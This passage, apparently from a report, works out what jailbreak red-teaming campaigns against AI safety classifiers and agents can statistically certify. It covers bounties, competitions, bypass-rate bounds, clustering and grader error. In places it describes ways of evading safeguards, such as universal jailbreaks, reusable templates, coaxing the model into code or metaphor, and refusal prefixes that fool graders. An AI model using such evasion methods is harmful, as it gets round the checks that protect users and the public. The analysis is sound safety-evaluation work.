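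Gray Swan has continued the competition, holding six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty on hidden-instruction attacks against agents in production. It calls the bounty the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge to date but gives no number of attempts or participants. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also called its competition the largest to date, and published those numbers.

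### Hours, expert time and dollars

Hours are a poor measure of how many attempts were made because attackers work at different speeds. Participants in Anthropic's demo averaged about 81 chats an hour, and red-teamers in the production campaign averaged about 114 queries an hour. At those speeds, the 4,720 hours of the first bounty would amount to 380,000 to 540,000 queries. Uncertainty in the hours widens the range to 260,000 to 850,000.

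This estimate assumes that participants in the first bounty worked the same way as those in later ones. One query every half minute for hours suggests that many people used scripts or ran several conversations at once. A team that typed its prompts and read the answers would make far fewer attempts in the same time. The estimate also depends on how hours are measured. In the production campaign, Anthropic counted time in five-minute blocks, so a participant who sent a single query and then stopped would add five minutes to the total.

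UK AISI's searches, which took ten minutes and more than seven hours of expert time, succeeded, whereas the search that took Anthropic's red-teamers 4,720 hours failed. A single search also gives very little evidence about the average search time. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random at a steady rate, a first success after seven hours would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average of about two to 280 hours. UK AISI's comparison is still informative because the gap between ten minutes and seven hours is so large.

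FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* gives a lower limit of $14,200, at 95% confidence, on the cost of jailbreaking the two strongest models. The press release gave the same figure without a confidence level. FAR.AI calculated the limit separately for each model and domain of harm from the price of an attempt, the number of candidate jailbreaks and the attempts spent on each candidate. It considered one attacker who drops weak candidates after a quick screening and another who runs the full test on every candidate, so the cost of the same search can vary with the attacker's strategy.

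A cost in dollars is useful for judging what attackers can afford, but it changes when prices do. If a developer halves the price of its API, the estimated cost of an attack falls by about half, even though the safeguard is just as strong and the attack takes the same number of attempts.

### The campaigns side by side

| Campaign and target | Attackers and top reward | What counted as success | Reported effort | Outcome | Not reported or not tested |
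|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first bounty, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prototype classifiers | 183 active participants, $15,000 | All ten answers at half detail | About 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak | Number of queries |
| Anthropic's synthetic test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with later classifiers | Software | One answer covering a quarter of the topics | 10,000 prompts | 4.4% succeeded, against 86% without classifiers | Whether threshold tuning used the test prompts |
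| Anthropic's public demo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers | 339 participants, $20,000 | All eight answers with one strategy | Over 300,000 chats, about 3,700 hours | Four passed all levels, one universal jailbreak | Total harmful answers |
| Separate input and output classifiers, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Bounty hunters, at least $25,000 | More than five of eight answers at half detail | 695,000 queries | 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, four universal | Participants, total hours, successful queries |
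| Exchange classifier, Claude Opus 4 | Bounty hunters, at least $25,000 | Same | 226,000 queries | Two high-risk vulnerabilities, one universal | Participants, total hours, successful queries |
| Two-stage classifiers, Claude Opus 4 | Bounty hunters, $35,000 | Same | 569,000 queries | Five high-risk vulnerabilities | Participants, total hours, successful queries |
| Production classifiers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Bounty hunters, $35,000 | Same | 198,000 queries, 1,736 hours | One high-risk vulnerability, none universal | Participants, successful queries |
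| Gray Swan and UK AISI, agents on 22 models | Almost 2,000 participants, $171,800 pool | Agent breaks its rules | About 1.8 million attempts | Over 62,000 successes | Hours |
| Gray Swan's hidden-instruction competition, 13 models | 464 participants | Agent takes a harmful action | 271,588 chats | 8,648 successes | Results of chats nobody submitted |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard, four models | Software using public techniques | Works on over three quarters of a domain's requests | 1,500 attacks per model | None universal on two models, cost above $14,200 | Techniques not yet public |
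| UK AISI's expert tests | Government experts | Universal jailbreak | Ten minutes on one model, over seven hours on another | Found in every system tested | Number of attempts |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty | Vetted participants, $25,000 | One prompt, all ten answers, no moderation | None given | None given | Participants, attempts, hours |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty | Vetted participants, $25,000, later $50,000 | One prompt, all five answers, no moderation | None given | None given | Participants, attempts, hours |
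| OpenAI's red teaming of Astra, as described before release | Automated attackers, internal and external testers | Not stated | None given | 91.5% refusals on a cyber jailbreak set | Testers, attempts, hours |

Eight of these 14 campaigns have a reported number of attempts, which the organisers called prompts, chats or queries. The reports on Anthropic's first bounty and UK AISI's expert tests give time instead, and FAR.AI reports strategies and dollars. OpenAI's announcements of its two bounties and of Astra's testing give no measure of effort.

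Of the eight campaigns with a reported number of attempts, only the synthetic test and Gray Swan's two competitions also have a reported number of successful attempts, which is needed to calculate a bypass rate. Both competitions were about agents breaking their rules. For the campaigns in which people attacked a safeguard against weapons, Anthropic published how many strategies succeeded but not how many queries did. It has the tools to count them, since Sharma and colleagues got their 0.5% bypass rate by grading answers to a random tenth of the first bounty's queries. They didn't report how many queries were in that tenth.

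## The bypass rates those campaigns can certify

The table gives the Clopper-Pearson bound for the three campaigns whose organisers counted both attempts and successes, and for one model from one of them. The bounds assume independent attempts, which makes them look more certain than they are.

| Campaign | Successes | Attempts | Estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's synthetic test | about 440 | 10,000 prompts | 4.4% | 4.8%, or 1 in 21 |
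| Gray Swan and UK AISI, agents on 22 models | about 62,000 | 1.8 million | 3.4% | 3.5%, or 1 in 29 |
| Gray Swan's hidden-instruction competition, 13 models | 8,648 | 271,588 chats | 3.2% | 3.2%, or 1 in 31 |
| Same competition, Claude Opus 4.5 only | about 60 | about 12,000 chats | 0.5% | 0.6%, or 1 in 160 |

None of these results would certify a rate of one in 1,000. With hundreds or thousands of successes, the bound is just above the estimate, so more attempts would hardly lower it. If Anthropic's 4.4% came from the smaller held-out set of 5,681 prompts, the bound would be 4.9% instead of 4.8%.

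The choice of unit matters far more. Dividing Dziemian and colleagues' successes by submissions instead of chats raises the bound from 3.2% to 13.0%. A run with no bypasses on AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 prompts that Kaur uses as a standard example, would certify a bypass rate of at most one in 174. That is about the same as the bound for Claude Opus 4.5, with a twentieth of the attempts, but it would apply to a different and probably easier population of prompts.

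### Bounds for the four classifier systems

The same method works for the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, but because they counted high-risk vulnerabilities, it gives a bound on the discovery rate. For rates this low, the bound is the Poisson multiplier for the number of discoveries, divided by the number of queries. For the production system, with one discovery, it is

4.74 / 198,000 = 0.0000240, or about one in 42,000.

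The multipliers for two, five and 13 discoveries are 6.30, 10.51 and 20.67.

| System | Discoveries | Queries | Estimated rate | 95% upper bound | Bound if red-teamers had found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1 in 53,000 | 1 in 34,000 | 1 in 232,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 1 in 113,000 | 1 in 36,000 | 1 in 75,000 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 1 in 114,000 | 1 in 54,000 | 1 in 190,000 |
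| Production classifiers | 1 | 198,000 | 1 in 198,000 | 1 in 42,000 | 1 in 66,000 |

All four campaigns support a claim that the discovery rate is below one in 10,000, and none supports a claim of one in 100,000.

The production system has the lowest estimated discovery rate, but the lowest upper bound belongs to the two-stage system. Because the production system's estimate rests on a single discovery, its bound is almost five times the estimate, compared with about twice for the two-stage system. Another 59,000 queries without a discovery would have lowered the production system's bound to match the two-stage system's. On the present evidence, a developer could promise a lower maximum discovery rate for the two-stage system, even though the production system may well be better.

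The production result is also consistent with a rate as low as about one in 3.9 million, its 95% lower bound, so one discovery in 198,000 queries leaves a nearly hundredfold range of plausible rates. The result is similarly imprecise by Kaur's likelihood ratio, which favours a rate of one in 200,000 over one in 100,000 by a factor of only 1.35.

The order changes again if only universal jailbreaks count, meaning those that got answers to all eight questions with half the detail the unguarded model gives. Red-teamers found four in the oldest system and none in the newest, the production system. The upper bounds on the bypass rate are one in 76,000 for the oldest system and one in 66,000 for the newest. The oldest system's bound is lower, despite its four universal jailbreaks, because red-teamers sent it three and a half times as many queries.

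### Whether the newest system beats the oldest

The estimated discovery rate fell from one in 53,000 to one in 198,000, a factor of 3.7. To see how easily chance could produce such a gap, suppose both systems had the same true rate. Red-teamers made 14 discoveries in 893,000 queries across the two campaigns. Since 198,000 of those queries, or 22.2%, went to the production system, each discovery would have had a 22.2% chance of landing there. The chance that at most one of the 14 did is

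0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 ≈ 0.030 + 0.119 ≈ 0.15.

If the production system were no better than the old one, a gap this large in its favour would therefore appear about 15% of the time. The earlier figure of 12% is lower because it treats the old system's rate as known exactly. By the usual 5% standard, the test does not show that the two systems differ. It would have if red-teamers had found one vulnerability in about 293,000 queries instead of 198,000.

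The same calculation works for the other pairs.

| Comparison | Chance of a gap at least this large if the rates were equal |
|---|---|
| Exchange classifier against separate classifiers | 25% |
| Two-stage against separate classifiers | 11% |
| Production against separate classifiers | 15% |
| Production against two-stage classifiers | 51% |
| All three newer systems together against separate classifiers | 4.5% |

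The last row is the best evidence of progress. The three newer systems all read the answer together with the question, and they had eight discoveries in 993,000 queries combined, which suggests that the change of design helped. But the comparison was chosen after seeing the results, so the 4.5% is less impressive than it looks. The comparison also gives no reason to rank the three newer systems against each other.

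Anthropic's post about the production system puts most weight on the absence of a universal jailbreak, introducing it with "crucially", but this is statistically the weaker finding. If the production system were exactly as easy to break as the oldest one, there would still be about a 37% chance that red-teamers would find no universal jailbreak in 198,000 queries.

### Discovery rates and bypass rates

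A bound of one in 42,000 limits how often red-teamers come up with a high-risk vulnerability, not how often a query gets harmful help.

Cunningham and colleagues' results rule out the second reading. The one vulnerability in the production system had to produce at least six harmful answers. If each took its own query, at least six of the 198,000 queries succeeded, or one in 33,000, which is more than the supposed maximum of one in 42,000. For the oldest system, four strategies answered all eight questions and nine others answered at least six, which makes at least 86 successful queries, or one in 8,100. These are minimums because they leave out successes by weaker strategies, repeated successes, and every success that a red-teamer did not report.

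Anthropic's post blurs the distinction between the discovery rate and the share of attempts that succeed. It says that the production system has the "lowest successful attack rate of any approach we've ever tested", and that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half. The matching figures in the paper are discovery rates. The share of attempts that succeeded may have fallen too, but nobody has published it for these campaigns.

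In two earlier Anthropic campaigns, participants got harmful answers far more often than they found universal jailbreaks. In the public demo, Anthropic counted one universal jailbreak in more than 300,000 chats, but participants obtained at least 379 harmful answers, or roughly one per 800 chats. In the first bounty, nobody found a universal jailbreak, yet when Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the participants' queries, 0.5% succeeded. If participants sent about 380,000 queries, the low end of the range implied by the pace of later campaigns, then about 1,900 got past the classifiers by that measure. Many of those answers were probably less useful than their scores suggest, because participants had reworded the questions.

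#### A low discovery rate with a high bypass rate

The gap can also appear after a discovery. Suppose 1,000 people each send 198 queries to a safeguard, and only one of them finds a strategy that gets an answer to a forbidden question three times out of four. The discovery rate is one in 198,000 queries. The finder then posts the strategy online, and another 1,000 people each use it for 198 queries. About 148,500 of those queries succeed. The safeguard is the same, but its bypass rate has gone from almost nothing to 75% because the population of attempts has changed.

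The real numbers are similar. The strategy that broke the production system got answers to six or seven of the eight questions, so anyone who had it could expect help with most of them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a similar case from its competition. A one-message template with a slot for the harmful request caused violations in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though only 3.4% of all attempts in the competition succeeded.

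A bound on the discovery rate is still useful to a developer who can detect and fix a new strategy before it spreads. For other developers, it mostly indicates how long the safeguard will last before the first breach.

### Queries and hours needed at the observed pace

Certifying a bypass rate of one in 100,000 takes 299,572 queries without a bypass. The two largest classifier campaigns ran enough queries that they could have certified this rate if their red-teamers had found nothing. The largest, with 695,000 queries, could have certified it even with two discoveries, but its red-teamers found 13.

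Certifying a bypass rate of one in a million takes about three million queries with no successful bypass, 4.3 times as many as the largest classifier campaign made. Gray Swan's first competition was larger, with 1.8 million attempts, but even if all of them had targeted one system and failed, they would have been enough to certify a rate of only about one in 600,000.

Red-teamers in the production campaign sent about 114 queries an hour, and participants in the demo sent about 81.

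| Target | Clean queries needed | Hours at 114 an hour | Hours at 81 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 260 | 370 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 2,600 | 3,700 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 26,000 | 37,000 |

At the faster pace, three million queries take about 26,000 hours, or 13 years of full-time work for one person. The 183 active participants in Anthropic's first bounty worked an estimated 4,720 hours in two months, so at that rate they would need about 11 months. Any change to the classifiers in that time would mean starting the count again.

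A long campaign would also probably fail. If the production system's true discovery rate equals the best estimate of one in 198,000, red-teamers would make about 15 discoveries in three million queries. The system would have about a 22% chance of getting through even the test for one in 100,000 with no discoveries.

#### Discoveries per hour

Testing can also be measured in hours, which gives a bound for the first bounty, where there is no query count. Testers made one discovery in 1,736 hours on the production system, so the upper bound on its discovery rate is one per 366 hours. Participants in the first bounty found no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours, so the upper bound for that prototype is one per 1,600 hours, or one per 1,100 if the true number of hours was at the low end of the researchers' interval.

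The prototype seems much safer by this measure partly because a universal jailbreak is harder to find than a high-risk vulnerability. Nine reports in the first bounty came close to the later standard, with more than six of the ten questions answered at half detail. Counting those nine gives an upper bound of one per 300 hours, slightly worse than the production system's. By that count, the two systems are about equally safe, and the production system refuses far fewer harmless requests.

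### Counting people instead of queries

Dividing by queries assumes that each query is a fresh attempt at finding a universal jailbreak. It may be more natural to ask how many people out of those who tried managed to find one. In the first bounty none of the 183 active participants did, and the zero-failure formula gives

1 − 0.05^(1/183) = 1.62%.

The result is therefore consistent with about one in 62 such people being able to break the safeguard, given two months and similar rewards. At that rate, 43 attackers would have an even chance of producing at least one universal jailbreak, and 100 would have an 81% chance.

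Someone who never seriously attacked the system provides no evidence that it is hard to break, so dividing by all 405 people Anthropic invited would make the bound too low, at 0.7%. Participants filed 113 reports, and Sharma and colleagues set aside 28 of them, 17 as not applicable, nine for attacking the wrong domain and two because later submissions had replaced them. None of the remaining 85 contained a universal jailbreak, which gives a weaker upper bound of 3.5% per report.

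In the demo, one of 339 participants produced a universal jailbreak, which gives an upper bound of 1.4% per participant. Counting all four participants who answered every question raises the bound to 2.7%.

Cunningham and colleagues don't give the number of red-teamers in their campaigns. If those who attacked the production system worked about 26 hours each, the average in the first bounty, there were about 67 of them. One success among 67 people gives an upper bound of about 7%, or one in 14, on the success rate per person. The same campaign could yield a bound of one in 42,000 per query. Both bounds are valid, but the per-person bound is much closer to what a government worried about determined attackers would want to know.

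None of these campaigns had enough participants to show that fewer than one person in 1,000 can break a safeguard. That takes 2,995 people who all try and fail, 16 times as many as were active in the first bounty. Gray Swan's first competition had the most participants, almost 2,000. If all of them had seriously tried to break a particular system and none had succeeded, the result would have certified a rate below about one in 670.

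### When attack success rates can be compared

The calculations so far account for chance but assume that the campaigns measured the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons don't meet this assumption, and that confidence intervals can't fix them. Each rate only estimates a probability in some population, so a researcher comparing two rates first has to show that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing.

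Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after two years, and 40% of patients on the standard treatment are alive after three. The comparison is unfair at any sample size because the two percentages measure survival over different periods. They call the missing condition *conceptual coherence*. Their other condition, *measurement validity*, requires each test to measure the probability it claims to measure.

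Comparing jailbreak success rates can be misleading when the methods get different numbers of tries. In one published study, Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, against 31% for GCG. But Generation Exploitation drew 392 answers to each request and succeeded if the best-scoring one was harmful, while GCG got a single answer. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. A paper examining that comparison also tested the small open model Llama 2 7B Chat with 160 plain harmful requests, without a jailbreak, and drew 50 answers to each at a very random setting. At least one answer was harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study that used a different judge, the best jailbreak scored 88% on the same model, and many elaborate methods scored below 60%.

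A comparison can be invalid even when the true rates are equal. In one of their examples, two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and an automated judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. The judge misses more harmful answers from the first system and wrongly flags more harmless answers from the second, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

#### Applying the conditions to the classifier campaigns

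Chouldechova and colleagues define an attack success rate by the success criterion, the harmful requests, and the attackers' working conditions. Only the success criterion stayed the same across Cunningham and colleagues' four campaigns.

| System | Guarded model | Questions | Rewards and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Original eight | Original rules |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | Original eight | Original rules |
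| Two-stage classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | Four of eight replaced | Sample questions, free queries, larger prize for universal jailbreaks |
| Production classifiers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Four of eight replaced | Same as two-stage |

Chouldechova and colleagues warn against comparing success rates across kinds of harm, because nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the prompts. They liken this to comparing scores on a novice test in one subject with scores on a graduate test in another. Replacing half the questions creates the same problem on a smaller scale. The first bounty's questions varied widely in difficulty, and a high-risk vulnerability needs six answers out of eight, so swapping two easy questions for hard ones could turn a high-risk vulnerability into a near miss without any change to the classifiers.

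Cunningham and colleagues don't think the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 affects their comparison much, because earlier results showed that the system's robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The first bounty's replayed queries partly support this, since the classifiers blocked far more of them than safety training did. But those tests did not swap one guarded model for another, and the model can also affect how detailed the answers are. Attackers often get past classifiers by making the model write in code or metaphor, which makes it less capable. Two such attacks cut Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 74% to 49% and 32%. A model that handles disguised instructions better will give more detailed answers when attackers exploit the same gap in the classifiers, so more of its answers will reach half the unguarded model's detail.

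If free queries led people to send twice as many per idea, half of the 569,000 queries against the two-stage system would be extra. Without them, its bypass rate would be one in 57,000, almost the same as the oldest system's one in 53,000. The sample questions and the larger prize should have raised the rate, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

The two comparisons made under the most similar conditions are the exchange classifier against the separate classifiers, and the production system against the two-stage system. As far as the paper reports, only the guarded model and the classifiers changed within each pair. These are also the two differences that chance explains most easily, at 25% and 51%. Pooling the three newer systems gives a stronger statistical result but mixes two sets of questions and two sets of rewards.

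#### A fairer comparison

A better design would test the old and new safeguards at the same time, with the same people, questions and prizes, and without telling anyone which system they are attacking. Dziemian and colleagues' competition came close to this for models. It gave the models random names for each participant and listed them in an order that depended on those names, so the default model was effectively random. Testing at different times can distort the comparison. OpenAI's o3 joined Gray Swan's first competition late, and the organisers note that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. One likely reason is that participants had already practised on the other models.

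Even a fair comparison would need far more queries than anyone has sent. Kaur's figure for detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% is 3,679 attempts per system, and the number needed grows in inverse proportion to the rates. Detecting a drop in the discovery rate from one in 100,000 to one in 200,000 would take about 3.7 million queries on each system, more than four times as many as Cunningham and colleagues' four campaigns combined.

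## Dependent attempts, different attackers and grading errors

Every bound so far assumes that attempts are independent random draws from the population the claim is about, and that the grader makes no mistakes. Real campaigns violate all of these assumptions, and sending more attempts corrects only part of the resulting error.

### Attempts that resemble each other

Two attempts by the same red-teamer are usually more alike than attempts by two different people, because people reuse their favourite tricks. Attempts built from one template are also alike. Statisticians call a group of related attempts a *cluster* and measure their similarity by ρ, the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts in the same cluster. When ρ is 0 the attempts are independent, and when it is 1 they all succeed or all fail.

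Suppose a campaign consists of equal clusters of m attempts, and score each attempt 1 for a bypass and 0 otherwise. One score has variance p(1 − p), and two scores from the same cluster have covariance ρ × p(1 − p). The variance of a cluster's total adds up m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

m × p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) × ρ × p(1 − p) = m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If attempts were independent, the variance would be m × p(1 − p), so clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. This factor is the *design effect*, which Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, traces to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. In an example from Kaur, 25 prompts per template with a correlation of 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4, so the effective sample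 size is only about 29% of the number of prompts.

As an illustration, if 1,000 people had each sent 198 of the 198,000 queries in Anthropic's production campaign, with ρ = 0.01, the design effect would be 1 + 197 × 0.01 = 2.97, and the queries would count as about 67,000 independent ones. If none had succeeded, the bound would be one in 22,000 instead of one in 66,000. With the 67 people estimated earlier from the hours worked, and the same ρ, the queries would count as only about 6,500.

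Each additional query from the same person adds less information. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) shows that a cluster, here one person's queries, can never count as more than 1/ρ independent observations, where ρ is the correlation within the cluster. With ρ = 0.01, 1,000 people can provide the equivalent of at most 100,000 independent queries. Certifying a rate of one in 100,000 takes 299,572 independent queries, so by this measure those 1,000 people could never do it. With 6,000 people, about 592,000 queries, or 99 each, would be enough.

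A correlation of 0.01 between one person's attempts is large when successes are rare. If one attempt succeeded, the chance that another by the same person also succeeded is p + ρ(1 − p), where p is the bypass rate and ρ is the correlation. With a bypass rate of one in 100,000, that chance is about 1%, a thousand times the average. Someone who has found a working strategy can do far better than 1%. If a person with one success gets the next answer three times in four, ρ is close to 0.75, and the 198,000 queries are equivalent to about 1,300 independent ones.

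Nobody appears to have published ρ for a jailbreaking campaign. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), which tested which people chatbots name in their answers, the correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so 2,400 answers held only as much information as 407 independent ones. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found almost no clustering in votes from Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, because its users rarely repeat a prompt. Dependence can help when comparing systems. Every model in *Who Gets Named* answered the same prompts, so differences in difficulty between prompts cancelled out.

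### Clean results from clustered attempts

The effective sample size is only approximate for a zero-failure test, because the design effect describes how widely measured rates scatter around p, while the test depends on the probability that no attempt succeeds. Two campaigns can have the same p and ρ but different probabilities of recording no bypasses.

A *beta-binomial model* calculates that probability directly. Each person gets their own bypass rate, drawn from a Beta distribution with mean p and a spread set by ρ, and their attempts are independent given that rate. The chance that all m of a person's attempts fail is the product of

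(b + j) / (a + b + j), for j from 0 to m − 1,

with a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. The first factor is 1 − p, as before. Each later factor is closer to 1, because every failure makes it likelier that this person is a weak attacker, whose next failure is less surprising. To find the bound, the tester raises the product to the power of the number of people and solves for the p that makes it 5%.

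The table compares the two methods for 198,000 attempts with no bypass, 198 from each of 1,000 people.

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Bound from effective sample size | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 66,000 | 1 in 66,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.2 | 1 in 55,000 | 1 in 60,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.97 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 36,000 |
| 0.1 | 20.7 | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 9,600 |

The shortcut is too cautious here, by a factor of three in the last row. But the beta-binomial answer depends on its own assumption about how skill varies. If instead a few people succeed on about 1% of their attempts and everyone else never does, the bound with ρ = 0.01 is one in 29,000.

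A clean test can't show which of these is right. It can't be used to estimate ρ either, because when every attempt fails there is no variation to measure. The developer has to take ρ from earlier campaigns or assume it, and should commit to a value before the test, since a smaller ρ always makes the certificate look better. Kaur recommends publishing the Clopper-Pearson bound for the actual number of attempts alongside one from a model of the clustering. This is sensible as long as readers understand that the first bound is a best case.

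Campaigns with few people need a further correction. In one of Anglin's simulations, 20 people supplied about 30 texts each. Intervals based on the effective sample size contained the true value 93.0% of the time, which rose to 94.7% after also adjusting for the small number of people. Her simulated success rates averaged 90%, so these results could differ for rates near zero.

### Attackers who learn

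When a red-teamer rewrites each query based on the last reply, the chance of success changes over the course of the attempts, so no single probability p applies to all of them.

Suppose each attacker needs 500 queries to learn what the classifiers react to, after which one query in ten succeeds. A tester who gives 100 people 400 queries each will see 40,000 failures and report a bypass rate below one in 13,000. With 600 queries each, almost all of the 100 would bypass the classifiers at least once, and the overall rate would be about one in 60. The design effect can't correct for this, because the shorter test includes none of the later attempts, which succeed more often.

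Anthropic's public demo shows a similar pattern. All four participants who passed every level did so in the last two of its seven days. If each had been equally likely to finish on any day, the chance of this would be (2/7)^4, or 0.7%. Learning probably explains much of the pattern, but the prizes announced after two days and the time needed to complete eight levels would also make late finishes more likely.

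If attackers learn as they go, a clean result still bounds the average success rate over the attempts they made, where each attempt's rate depends on what the attacker knew at the time, but it doesn't bound the rate of the next attempt, which the attacker makes with more knowledge.

For this reason, Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial. An expert who sends 100 queries, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial needs a fresh start with a different operator and no shared information. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the calculation in their own favour by counting each query separately. By this count, showing that fewer than one campaign in 20 succeeds takes 59 campaigns that all fail. The first bounty's 183 participants would be enough only if they didn't share tips. The rule is too strict for a developer who only wants to know how many queries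 an attacker needs, because it counts a campaign of ten queries the same as one of ten thousand.

### Attackers outside the sample

The 569,000 queries in Anthropic's bounty on the two-stage system produced no jailbreak that answered all eight questions as fully as an unguarded model would. This gives an upper bound of about one in 190,000 on the rate at which a query discovers such a jailbreak. In a footnote to this result, Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the system with "substantial effort and automated tools". The paper doesn't give the number of experts, how many hours or queries they used, or how detailed the answers were.

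The bound applies only to queries by people like the bounty's participants, working under its rules and rewards, so the experts' success doesn't contradict it. Because the experts had different skills and tools, even a hundred times as many bounty queries, all unsuccessful, would not have put a limit on their success rate.

How much this matters depends on how many real attackers are unlike the sample. Let w be the share of attempts that come from such attackers. Since the test did not sample them, their bypass rate could in principle be as high as 100%, so the upper bound on the overall rate is

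w + (1 − w) × (bound for the sampled population).

If 1% of attempts come from outside the sampled population, the bound on the overall bypass rate is about 1%, however low the bound for the sampled population is. To certify a rate of one in 10,000 when the sampled population's bound is one in 190,000, the developer would have to know that fewer than about one attempt in 10,600 comes from outside. These figures assume that every outside attempt succeeds, which is far too pessimistic if the outsiders are ordinary users, and much less so if they are experts with automated tools.

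Kaur makes the same argument more generally and also measures how much two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, differ from real use. In one comparison, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic, though their designers never intended them to. No one knows whether they resemble real attacks, because there is no large public collection of real attacks. Kaur thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

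Even within a single campaign, the bound depends on which participants are counted. Anthropic reported 339 participants for its demo, counting only those who passed at least one question. In total, 13,960 people tried it, in more than 800,000 chats. One universal jailbreak among 13,960 people gives an upper bound of 0.034% per person, about 40 times lower than the bound for the 339. The narrower group is better for judging experienced attackers, but selecting people by their success makes the safeguard look weaker than it would against everyone who tried.

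The type of attack changes the numbers even more. Anthropic's early classifiers let through 4.4% of synthetic prompts, most of them built from known techniques. Against its later systems, bounty hunters found a high-risk vulnerability at most about once per 100,000 queries. The first rate is thousands of times the second, but neither can substitute for the other because the systems differ, and the first counts single answers while the second counts strategies that work on most of the questions. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on automated tests can lead developers to overfit to a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular human red teaming as well.

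### Bypasses that the grader misses

Let s be the share of real bypasses that the grader catches, often called its *recall*. If the bypass rate is p, the grader flags bypasses at a rate of only sp, and the chance that n attempts produce none is (1 − sp)^n. The usual bound therefore applies to sp, and the bound on p is about

3 / (s × n).

A grader that catches half of all bypasses doubles the bound, or doubles the number of attempts needed for the same bound.

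In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) measured the recall of four automated graders on 596 model answers that people had already labelled. One grader was a classifier trained for the task, and the other three were general chat models given a short grading prompt. The last two columns are calculated from Gao's recall figures.

| Grader | Share of bypasses caught | Bound rises by | Clean attempts to certify 1 in 10,000 |
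|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 1.03 times | 30,800 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 1.5 times | 46,200 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 5.7 times | 172,000 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 17 times | 508,000 |

The three chat models are small, and Gao did not tune their prompts, so AI companies' graders are probably better. But a developer has to measure s before correcting for it, and that measurement is uncertain too. If a grader catches all of 50 known bypasses, the 95% lower bound on s is 0.05^(1/50), or 94%. If it catches all of ten, the lower bound is 74%. The bound on s and the bound on the bypass rate can each be wrong 5% of the time, so a certificate that combines them has only 90% confidence unless the developer makes both stricter.

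An average value of s can also hide a kind of answer that the grader nearly always misses. When Gao put a one-sentence refusal in front of harmful answers that chat-model graders had correctly flagged, the graders reversed their verdicts on 39% to 88% of them. The HarmBench classifier reversed only 0.4%. A jailbroken model may well apologise before it complies, or answer in code. In its demo, Anthropic found that its grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. Rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. That is 26 times a bypass rate of one in 10,000, though it doesn't translate directly into missed bypasses per query, because participants chose which answers to submit.

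Repeated verdicts from the same grader are correlated, so they add less information than independent verdicts would. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to repeated verdicts on one item. At an assumed correlation of 0.5, five verdicts count for about 1.7 independent ones. If the grader always misses a certain kind of answer, all five verdicts on it will be wrong.

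### False alarms

A grader that wrongly flags harmless answers makes a safeguard look worse than it is. This is safer than missing real bypasses, but it adds a lot of review work in large tests. Certifying a bypass rate of one in a million takes three million attempts, and a grader with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them. If the safeguard meets the target, the flagged answers would include at most about three real bypasses on average. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take about 500 hours, but without review even a perfect safeguard would fail the test.

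False-alarm rates can be much higher than 0.1%. Gao's figures imply that the HarmBench classifier, which had the best recall, wrongly flagged about 52 of 326 harmless answers, or 16%. Most answers in a red-team campaign are plain refusals and should be easier to grade than those in Gao's set.

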